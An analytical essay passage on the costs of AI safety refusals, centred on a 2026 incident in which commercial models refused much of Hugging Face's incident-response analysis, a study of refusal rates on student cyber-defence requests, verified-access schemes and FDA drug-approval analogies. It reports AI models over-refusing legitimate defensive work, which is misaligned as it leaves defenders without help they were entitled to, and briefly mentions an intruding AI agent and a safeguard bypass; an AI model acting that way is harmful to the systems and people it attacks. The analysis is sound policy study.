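A developer whose coding assistant blocks a command can still run it by hand. Someone using a model on a provider's computers can't override the provider's safeguards, but can switch to another model. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets, did this in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Refusals can therefore push people towards less guarded models, though one incident can't show how often this happens or whether it does more harm than the refusals prevent.

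### The lockout at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion by an AI agent. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and wanted language models to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and access keys the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face believed the safeguards could not distinguish somebody responding to an attack from an attacker.

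The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it had tried earlier did not refuse everything. Hugging Face later named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

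The disclosure doesn't state how much time the refusals took up, but it was probably short if the whole analysis took hours. If so, the refusals did little damage, but only because Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A company without those resources might have had to work through the log by hand, and meanwhile it would not have known which stolen keys the intruder could still use.

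Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. That alone would have been a good reason to use a local model, but Hugging Face tried the hosted models first, so it was the refusals that prompted the switch. The company advises other defenders to vet a capable local model before an incident, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

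David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) presents the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. It is, but a model that will read attack code for a defender will probably do so for an attacker too. The incident also can't show whether safeguards would have stopped the intruder, because OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intruder consisted of its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals and without its usual safeguards.

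A US ban on Chinese models would have removed the alternative model that Hugging Face used. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban would have stopped an American company from defending its own networks. That overstates the effect, because Hugging Face could have tried an open-weight model from another country or analysed the log more slowly. The harm done by a provider's veto depends partly on which other models exist and who may use them, neither of which the provider controls.

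### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Of the three 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The study counted refusals in the models' own replies, so it does not isolate the effect of a separate evaluator, but a student is in much the same position whether the model or an evaluator refuses the request.

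| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" | 21.8% |
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
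| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without attack vocabulary as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote them for different purposes, and requests that mention exploits may well involve riskier tasks. The models were also not simply reacting to keywords. Given one refused and one accepted request, a classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning would identify the refused one about 83% of the time. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and signs of authorisation would do so about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing.

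The finding about authorisation has better support, because Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to remove signs of authorisation, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The published percentages imply roughly 130 such requests, so the difference is about ten refusals. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, but the same arithmetic suggests there were only about ten of these requests.

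A model has some reason to distrust these statements, since an attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team". If attackers and defenders make the claim equally often, it doesn't help tell them apart, and the model should ignore it. The model should treat the claim as a warning only if attackers make it more often. That may be true of the jailbreak attempts (efforts to trick a model out of its safeguards) that developers train against, but probably not of students in a competition.

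The true refusal rate may be lower than 12.2%. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". When three of them checked 200 replies by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. Some requests were also not plainly defensive. In one, a student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

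The 0% refusal rate for log analysis seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face, but it may result from how the study sorted requests. Each request went into the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis was checked last. A request to examine a log for malware would therefore have counted as malware analysis, which the models refused about a third of the time.

Campbell and colleagues do not show how much the refusals hurt the students' defence. They describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they do not report the results of that comparison. A student could also rephrase a refused request. Campbell and colleagues raise the possibility that an automated defender might fail at that step instead, but they did not test any agents.

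Evidence about newer models is thinner. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from security researchers whose sessions with Claude had stopped working. Once a message had triggered a safeguard, even a harmless follow-up could fail, so they had to start again. According to Kilo, a coding-tools company, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 in June that safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all kinds of work, so the share among security teams could be much higher.

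Providers also have strong reasons to tighten their safeguards after a reported failure. In June, the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier to block the technique before the model returned on 1 July. Hugging Face met its refusals about two weeks later, but its disclosure doesn't connect them to the new classifier. Pressure can also lead providers to loosen safeguards. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions while still blocking most research that could help cause harm.

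### When refused users go elsewhere

A stricter threshold can do more harm than good by displacing legitimate users, even if every additional block is correct. Suppose a provider tightens its threshold and stops 2 more harmful acts, but also drives away 20 legitimate users, who each do 100 tasks with a less guarded model. Their accident rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, so over 2,000 tasks they can expect 6 accidents instead of 2. The 4 additional accidents outnumber the 2 harmful acts prevented.

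Each departing user adds 0.2 accidents on average. If an accident is as bad as a harmful act, the added accidents cancel out the change's benefit when 10 users leave. All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Version of the example | Departures at which the change breaks even |
|---|---|
| As above | 10 |
| A harmful act does ten times as much damage as an accident | 100 |
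| The accident rate elsewhere is 0.15% | 40 |
| One of the 2 harmful acts happens anyway, with another model | 5 |

The provider would probably see the change as a success. Its records would show 2 fewer harmful acts and 2 fewer accidents, because the 20 users who left would no longer have accidents on its system. It would count 4 fewer harms while the total rose by 2. This is worse than the missing evidence about false blocks, because here the available evidence is misleading.

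The example leaves out any useful work that departing users stop doing, and counting it would make the stricter threshold look worse. The example also assumes that these users have more accidents elsewhere, which may not be true. Hugging Face's move to a local model reduced one risk, since no credentials went to an outside company. Skilled responders working on their own machines may have few accidents with any model, while inexperienced users who download an unguarded model might have many.

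Many people use models without safeguards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers describe them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. As a vendor, ThreatDown has an interest in making the threat look large. One person or automated system can also download a model many times, so the number of users could be far smaller. The count doesn't record why the models were downloaded, and the reasons might include research, curiosity, fiction and crime as well as frustration with refusals.

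Hugging Face is the only case here where the evidence isolates refusal as the cause of switching. The competition study measured refusals but not what the students did next. The Claude Code users who turned off permission checks were often avoiding constant prompts, not refusals. A provider could learn more by applying a stricter threshold to randomly chosen customers and comparing how many left with the rest. It would still need outside information on where they went and what happened there, because its own records would not contain it.

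### Verified access for defenders

A provider can reduce false blocks without loosening its safeguards for everyone if it knows who is asking. In an invented example, 1,000 requests contain similar attack code, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers, and the evaluator can't tell them apart. Blocking a defender causes a loss of 1, while helping an attacker causes a loss of 200. The total loss is 990 if the provider blocks every request and 2,000 if it passes every request, so it should block them all. If a verification scheme clears 90% of the defenders and none of the attackers, the provider can pass the cleared requests, and the loss falls to 99. Even if the scheme mistakenly clears one attacker, the loss is only 299.

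The evaluator in this example can still only veto actions, but verification makes its estimate of harm more accurate by adding information that is harder to fake than a claim in a request.

OpenAI began such a scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By May, it had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The ordinary model declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the defender asks it to try the attack on a live target, it declines, but the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how the scheme is meant to work but don't establish how reliable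 it is.

OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders covered malware analysis, so Hugging Face might have avoided the lockout by joining beforehand. OpenAI added the company only after the incident, when Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with open models. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, claimed that no leading provider offered responders a verified way around the safeguards, SecureWorld reported. But OpenAI had such a scheme, and Anthropic was already accepting requests for exemptions in April. Still, a scheme is little help to responders who first encounter a safeguard during an attack if it takes days to admit them.

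Verification under Anthropic's current scheme may come too late for a company under attack. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, the company aims to give applicants a decision, or ask them for more information, within seven business days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. On that timetable, a company that applied on the first day might have waited until 20 July for a reply, a week after the attack ended. Anthropic's models still help unverified users with tasks such as sorting security alerts, but its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis.

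The scheme also leaves some defenders out. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, and Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm or that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that investigates break-ins for its customers needs separate approval for that service, and many victims of an attack call in such outside specialists, as Hugging Face did.

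A developer deciding how widely to grant access is also choosing between the two kinds of error. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI was opening its scheme to many more defenders. A narrow scheme admits fewer attackers by mistake but leaves more defenders with the ordinary safeguards. If those defenders switch to open models, the narrow scheme also adds to displacement.

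Verified responders still have reasons to switch models. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt and it plans to let others keep the data in storage they control. A responder with a log full of stolen passwords may still prefer a local model. That preference is reasonable, but it makes displacement harder to measure, because some verified defenders would use open models even if they were never refused.

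### A weaker model instead of a refusal

When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar fallback for Scientist AI. A weaker answer is often much more useful than none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, but fell significantly when refusals counted as failures.

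Those tests measured general ability, and on security work the fallback may refuse too. Fable 5 had returned with this fallback before the attack on Hugging Face, yet Hugging Face reported refusals from both Fable and Opus. Anthropic may have had good reason to restrict Opus as well, but a fallback that refuses the same request doesn't help the user.

A fallback also has to be better than the models people could switch to, or they will have little reason to stay. If it kept some of them, the provider could continue to watch for misuse. Anthropic explains that users of the later Opus 5 and 5.5 can turn off the automatic switch to the fallback. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather rephrase a question than receive a worse answer, but an agent working overnight would have to wait for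 the user.

### What switching costs and what a veto still prevents

How much responders lose by switching models depends on how good the alternative is. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

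AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because there were fewer of them.

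For a defender who can run GLM-5.2, switching to it therefore seems to mean giving up several months of progress. Price need not be an obstacle, since AISI estimates that a long test run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But AISI's tests measure skill at attacking systems, and reading an intruder's log requires partly different skills. Hugging Face's experience is more direct evidence that GLM-5.2 was good enough for that work.

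Attackers can switch models just as easily, so a veto on a closed model prevents only the additional damage that model would allow. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose a refused attacker can still do 150 of the 200 units of damage with an open model. Blocking an attacker then prevents only 50 units. Passing all 1,000 requests adds 500 units of damage, while blocking them all causes defenders a loss of 990 units, so the provider should now pass them. If the open model allows only 50 units of damage, blocking an attacker prevents 150, and the provider should still block all the requests.

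Verification makes the veto easier to justify in both cases. Once the provider has verified 90% of the defenders, the remaining requests come from 99 defenders and 10 attackers. Blocking these requests causes a loss of 99 and prevents a loss of at least 500. A strict safeguard for unverified users can therefore be worthwhile even when attackers have a fairly good alternative, as long as most defenders can get verified.

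The gap may be larger for the newest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI does not assume that open models will match them as quickly. The Decoder reported that in a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attack tasks. Sacks's argument that American models should do whatever Chinese models do overlooks this difference in ability, because the same request can be more dangerous when a more capable model answers it.

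A veto on the best closed models mostly provides a delay, since open models may later reach the same level without the safeguards. AISI describes the gap as a period in which defenders with access to those closed models can prepare. A wait of seven business days for approval takes up less than a tenth of a four-month gap, so a company that applies early loses little of it. A defender who never gets approved may spend the whole period using a weaker model.

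## Drug regulators that can refuse a treatment but not propose one

In the United States, companies develop and test new drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they may sell them. The FDA can't invent a treatment or make a company develop one. A patient may have no substitute for a drug the FDA has not approved, whereas a computer user whose request a model refuses can often find another model within hours. The FDA considers a drug's possible benefits as well as its risks, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. A veto-only evaluator does not count benefits. Economists have been estimating the harm from the FDA's refusals and delays since at least 1973.

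### Errors that people can see

Doctors can often identify the patients a harmful drug has injured, but not those a delayed drug would have saved. An official who fears blame therefore has more reason to worry about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one.

In 1962, President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm became known, as an article from the Cato Institute (2024) points out, although people often say the agency had rejected it. The agency might well have approved it later. The delay was plainly right only in hindsight, because other countries had already allowed the drug and its effects had been seen in their patients.

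Comparing countries can also reveal false blocks. From 1963 to 1973, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain while the FDA approved none, according to another Cato Institute article. High blood pressure causes strokes, so people probably died because of the delay.

### The law of 1962

After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of drugs with a new active ingredient after the law with the number predicted from earlier market trends. The law appeared to have cut their number from 41 a year to 16, with a standard error of less than 2.5, according to Mulligan (2022). New drugs in the United States also fell by 54% relative to Britain, which makes it less likely that the decline came from researchers everywhere running out of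 ideas.

The fall in new drugs did harm only if some of the missing drugs would have worked, since the law was meant to keep useless ones out. Peltzman checked this using expert ratings and sales data. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective were more common before 1963 but made up a slightly larger share of sales afterwards. New drugs as a whole also held their sales no better after the FDA began certifying that they worked. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones, and he put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

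Sales are an imperfect measure of a drug's health benefits, because doctors can keep prescribing a useless drug for years. The drop in new drugs is better established than the size of the loss.

Peltzman attributed the drop to the cost of complying with the law. If he was right, much of the loss came from drugs that companies never submitted, so counting the FDA's refusals would not measure it. An evaluator can do harm without blocking anything if meeting its requirements is so expensive that fewer people make proposals.

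### How strict to be about a deadly disease

An ineffective drug may pass a trial by luck, or an effective one may fail. Regulators usually limit the chance of the first error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the limit that would minimise total harm to patients for each of 25 deadly diseases. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

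The calculation needs an estimate of the harm from each error. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper, use a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. They estimate the severity of a disease as

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease),

where each year of disability counts in proportion to how bad it is. With American figures for 2010, this gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which doctors could already treat fairly well. Rejecting an effective drug costs each patient the severity of the disease. Approving an ineffective one costs each patient 0.07, the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that half of the drugs that companies test are effective.

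For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one. In the break-even formula, the untreated disease is part of D, the loss under the default. The table below applies these figures to 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for each disease, with trials of the size that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate to be best. The total loss is 0.07 for each ineffective drug approved plus the disease's severity for each effective drug rejected, excluding any harm during the trial.

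| Disease | Patients in each half of the trial | Limit on false approvals | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 1,027 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 1,027 | 27.9% | 27.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Prostate cancer | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Prostate cancer | 2,414 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Prostate cancer | 2,414 | 27.9% | 27.9 | under 0.1 | 1.95 |

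For pancreatic cancer, the usual 2.5% limit does about five times as much harm as the looser one. It rejects 25 more drugs that don't work, but also 18 more that do, and rejecting an effective drug does much more harm than approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, the looser limit would do about eleven times as much harm as the best limit for that disease, because an effective drug can do less good there while side effects matter just as much.

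A larger trial could reduce both errors. A trial for pancreatic cancer drugs would need about 2,260 patients in each half to approve only 2.5% of ineffective drugs while still rejecting only 1.2% of effective ones. But recruiting and following them takes time, during which other patients go without the drug. In the model, each extra patient per half adds a loss equal to 0.004% of the loss from rejecting an effective drug. The longer wait would add about 3.5 to the total loss, while having fewer false approvals would reduce it by only about 1.8.

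These results depend heavily on the generous assumption that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, whereas a new cancer drug may extend life by only a few months. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm of rejecting it would be 0.07 per patient. Montazerhodjat and Lo's best limit for a viral pneumonia with that severity, and a similarly small number of patients, is 4.5%. There is still a case for being more lenient with deadly diseases, but a limit of 28% is far too high for a drug that helps only a little. The model also assumes that half of all candidates work. If only one in five did, the ratio of harm between the two errors would shift fourfold towards strictness.

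A looser limit could lower that share, because companies choose what to test. According to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), nearly all approved drugs could be ineffective if the limit were higher than C/R, where C is the cost of a trial and R is what the company earns from approval. A company would then profit on average from testing a drug it knows is useless. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) puts the cost of a final-stage trial at about $200 million. At that cost, testing a useless drug is profitable on average only if approval would earn more than $8 billion under a 2.5% limit, or about $720 million under a 27.9% limit.

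*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* therefore suggests that the FDA might loosen the limit for less lucrative drugs. For a deadly disease with few patients and small profits, severity and incentives both favour a looser limit. If the market is large, severity still favours a looser limit but incentives favour a stricter one, because a limit based on severity alone would attract too many bad drugs.

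### Faster reviews and rushed approvals

Even if the FDA eventually approves every good drug, the wait harms patients. Under a 1992 law, the agency collects fees from companies and in return aims to decide on their applications by a deadline. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

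Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the effect of this law and its renewals from drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals. They valued the combined gain to consumers and producers at $14–31 billion, which they converted to health benefits of 140,000–310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, using the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that faster review caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. The lowest estimate of the gain is still two and a half times this loss.

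A separate summary by Philipson and Sun gives a narrower margin, with a gain of $18–31 billion and a cost from reduced safety of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, the law's gain exceeds its cost by only $1.4 billion. Neither the gain nor the loss is a count of patients who lived or died. The estimated loss in years of life also covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stay on sale with a new warning.

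Other evidence suggests that deadlines make some decisions worse. By 2008, the FDA's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. A study published that year by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported by KFF Health News, found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that received more time. Reviewers who run out of time may approve a drug despite remaining doubts.

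Carpenter and his co-authors counted safety problems, which are not the same as net harm. A drug that later needs a warning may have helped many more people than it injured, and patients got it sooner. So deadlines could save lives overall and still lead the FDA to approve some drugs too hastily. The best response would be to keep the deadlines but extend them for the few drugs that reviewers still have serious doubts about. A goal that covers 90% of drugs leaves some room for this, and no law requires the FDA to meet it.

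### Access before approval

Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to approve a drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, a company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used to predict such a benefit, and runs a confirmatory trial afterwards, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains. In cancer, the surrogate may be whether a tumour shrinks. This gives the agency a third option besides full approval and refusal, and it produces evidence that a refusal would have prevented. Accelerated approval protects patients only if companies finish the confirmatory trial and the agency withdraws drugs that fail it.

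Expanded access lets people with serious diseases and no good alternative take an unapproved experimental drug outside a trial if the company and the FDA both agree. A 2018 "right to try" law removed the need for FDA permission for some drugs that have passed early safety tests, but the company must still consent. These routes lower D for the patients who use them, but the FDA still withholds the drug from everyone else. They could also slow trials if many patients used them instead of enrolling.

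During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s and early 1990s, buyers' clubs imported unapproved drugs and sold them to members, who had a fatal disease and few or no approved treatments. This displacement was a reasonable choice for many patients, but some of the drugs were useless. Dextran sulfate, which clubs brought in from Japan, turned out to be barely absorbed when swallowed. Buyers also had to trust suppliers whose products nobody had inspected. In 1988, the FDA said it would let patients import small amounts of unapproved drugs for their own use, which accepted part of the displacement instead of trying to stop it.

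It is hard to tell whether the clubs improved their members' health overall, because people took many different drugs outside any trial. The FDA's refusals could have harmed these patients both by withholding a drug that worked and by leaving them to buy one that didn't. Mulligan found a similar pattern before the approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, when people heavily used remedies outside the FDA's control that might have been unsafe or ineffective. He argues that any estimate of the harm from a delay is incomplete unless it accounts for such substitutes.

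### Changes in 2026

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that one good trial and confirmatory evidence would be the default basis for approving a new drug. The agency had traditionally expected two trials. Prasad and Makary point out that the law has allowed approval on one trial since 1997 (*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). The confirmatory evidence can come from animal studies, related drugs or patients' records.

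The number of trials matters because errors multiply. Suppose that each trial passes 2.5% of ineffective drugs and 90% of effective ones.

| Trials a drug must pass | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1,600 | 19% |
| One | 1 in 40 | 10% |

With 100 drugs of each kind, the change lets through nine more effective drugs and about 2.4 more ineffective ones. On Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures, that is worthwhile even for prostate cancer, because the benefit is 0.45 and the harm is 0.17. If each effective drug removes only a tenth of the disease's burden, the benefit falls to 0.045 and two trials are better. Confirmatory evidence should screen out some of the ineffective drugs, but in April the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) said it was unclear whether the FDA would put more emphasis on that evidence.

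Cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases often needed only one trial already, so the change mostly affects drugs for common diseases, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. The old practice thus roughly matched strictness to severity, and the new default removes part of that difference in strictness. That would be a mistake where a common disease is mild or already has good treatments, unless reviewers still ask for a second trial. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials also objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

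Two draft guidance documents from early 2026 could let the FDA fit its standards more closely to each drug. One covers Bayesian analysis, in which earlier trials of a drug can supply the prior. The FDA issued similar guidance for medical devices in 2010, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the draft allows trials without a fixed limit on false approvals in some cases, if the company and the FDA agree. That would make room for limits like those of Isakov and colleagues, though the draft does not require them.

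The other document sets out a route for therapies made for individual patients, based on a plausible mechanism by which the therapy would work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). A conventional trial is hardly possible when almost nobody else has the same condition, so requiring one would amount to refusing the therapy.

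The agency has not become more lenient about everything. AJMC reported that in the same week as the one-trial announcement, it agreed to review a Moderna flu vaccine that it had earlier refused to consider. When the FDA refuses to review an application, it blocks a product without estimating its benefit, which is the closest it comes to behaving like a veto-only evaluator.

### Weighing benefits without proposing drugs

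The FDA shows that an institution can weigh the benefits of a proposal without being able to make one. A company chooses the drug and supplies evidence of its benefits, and the agency weighs that evidence against the risks. If the agency refuses the drug, it cannot market one of its own. The FDA example does not establish whether an AI evaluator could also keep judging separate from proposing.

Even at the FDA, evaluating treatments is not fully separate from proposing them. The agency tells companies what evidence it will accept, which affects the drugs they develop. Its new route for individual therapies will probably lead to proposals that nobody would otherwise have made. Companies still decide what to submit, but an evaluator that announces its standards in advance has some influence over the proposals it receives.

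The separation can also leave a useful treatment unapproved. An old drug may work against a new disease, but if rivals can sell cheap copies, no company has much reason to spend $200 million on testing it. The FDA can't approve that use until somebody applies.

Weighing benefits against risks is safer in drug approval than it would be for an automated evaluator, for several reasons. The FDA takes months over a decision, while a guardrail may have to decide in seconds. The FDA's human reviewers can question the company and each other, and the company can appeal a refusal or submit better evidence. In July 2025, the agency began publishing the letters that explain its refusals, starting with more than 200 for drugs it later approved. Outsiders can use these letters to check the agency's reasoning, whereas the record of an AI guardrail's blocks usually stays with the company that runs it.

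A doctor and a patient can still decide against a drug after the FDA approves it, so an over-optimistic estimate of its benefit does not by itself cause anyone to take it. An AI agent's command, however, usually runs as soon as a guardrail approves it.

An automated evaluator has no career to protect, but it might still learn to be too strict if its developers trained it on past decisions by human regulators who were too strict because they feared visible errors more than invisible ones.

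## Whether harm by inaction should count, and rules that count it

When the FDA delays a good drug, patients die of a disease the agency did not cause. Philosophers disagree about whether these deaths are easier to justify than deaths from a drug the agency should have rejected. A veto-only evaluator is more extreme than either side because it gives no weight to harm it could have prevented by allowing an action.

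### Doing harm and allowing it

James Rachels described two cases in 1975. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. An evaluator that followed this view would give equal weight to a death that results from blocking an action and one that results from approving an action. The break-even formula also does this.

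Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the police need less justification than other people to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as anyone else's. Smith and Jones both lack any justification, so their conduct can be equally bad even if killing normally needs a stronger justification than letting someone die. An evaluator decides whether an action may go ahead, which is a question about justification, so its designers can learn less from the bathtub cases than it first appears.

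Quinn and Philippa Foot both base the distinction between doing and allowing harm on rights. A right against interference is usually stronger than a right to help, so it takes more to justify killing somebody than not saving them. Quinn argues that if others could injure or kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why rights against interference, rather than other rights, should come first. Fiona Woollard answers that people own their bodies and belongings only if others may neither damage them nor demand their use, so ownership requires both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

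None of this supports giving harms of omission zero weight. Foot and Quinn accept that people have a right to be helped, though it is weaker than their right not to be harmed. On their view, an evaluator could discount the harm that follows from blocking an action, but a large enough harm would still justify allowing an action that risks causing a smaller one.

Woollard's argument also suggests that harm an evaluator allows should be discounted less than harm a person allows. A permission to allow harm protects people from having their lives taken over by the needs of others. An evaluator presumably has no life of its own to protect, although its owner does. But the people an AI agent might injure need as much protection from a machine as from a human. Frances Kamm similarly argues that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply equally to machines, while reasons based on the agent's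 personal point of view might not.

### Whether a veto only allows harm

Suppose an agent is about to restart a hospital's failing server and the evaluator vetoes the restart. The evaluator did more than stand by, because it stopped a rescue, though it did not break the server. Philosophers discuss similar cases of someone removing a safety net from under a falling person. Foot is usually read as saying that this allows harm, since it only removes a barrier to a process already under way. Quinn counts it as doing harm, because the person who removes the net acts.

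Under Quinn's test, whether an evaluator does harm or merely allows it by blocking a command depends on how the software is set up. If an agent's commands run unless the evaluator interrupts them, a block is an action, so the evaluator does harm. If each command needs the evaluator's approval to run, a block is a failure to act, so the evaluator merely allows harm. The patients are equally badly off either way, and it would be strange if their deaths counted for less because an engineer had chosen to require approval.

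Jeff McMahan's account depends more on who was providing the help. In one of his cases, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give away 10% of the man's income to save people in a poor village. The man phones to stop the payment, and McMahan holds that he only allows the deaths. In another case, a firefighter puts a net under somebody who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away, which McMahan counts as killing. He counts withdrawing help as allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and if the help either needs more from that person or has not yet begun to work.

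By this test, a company that stops its own agent from repairing a stranger's server only allows the damage. The AI providers whose models refused Hugging Face also withheld their own help. But the stopped Waymo car that delayed an ambulance interfered with someone else's rescue, and when the FDA refuses a drug, it prevents a company from supplying a willing patient. Both cases are much closer to doing harm. Ignoring omissions is therefore harder to justify for an evaluator that controls what people do with their own tools than for one that controls only its provider's resources.

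### The paralysis argument

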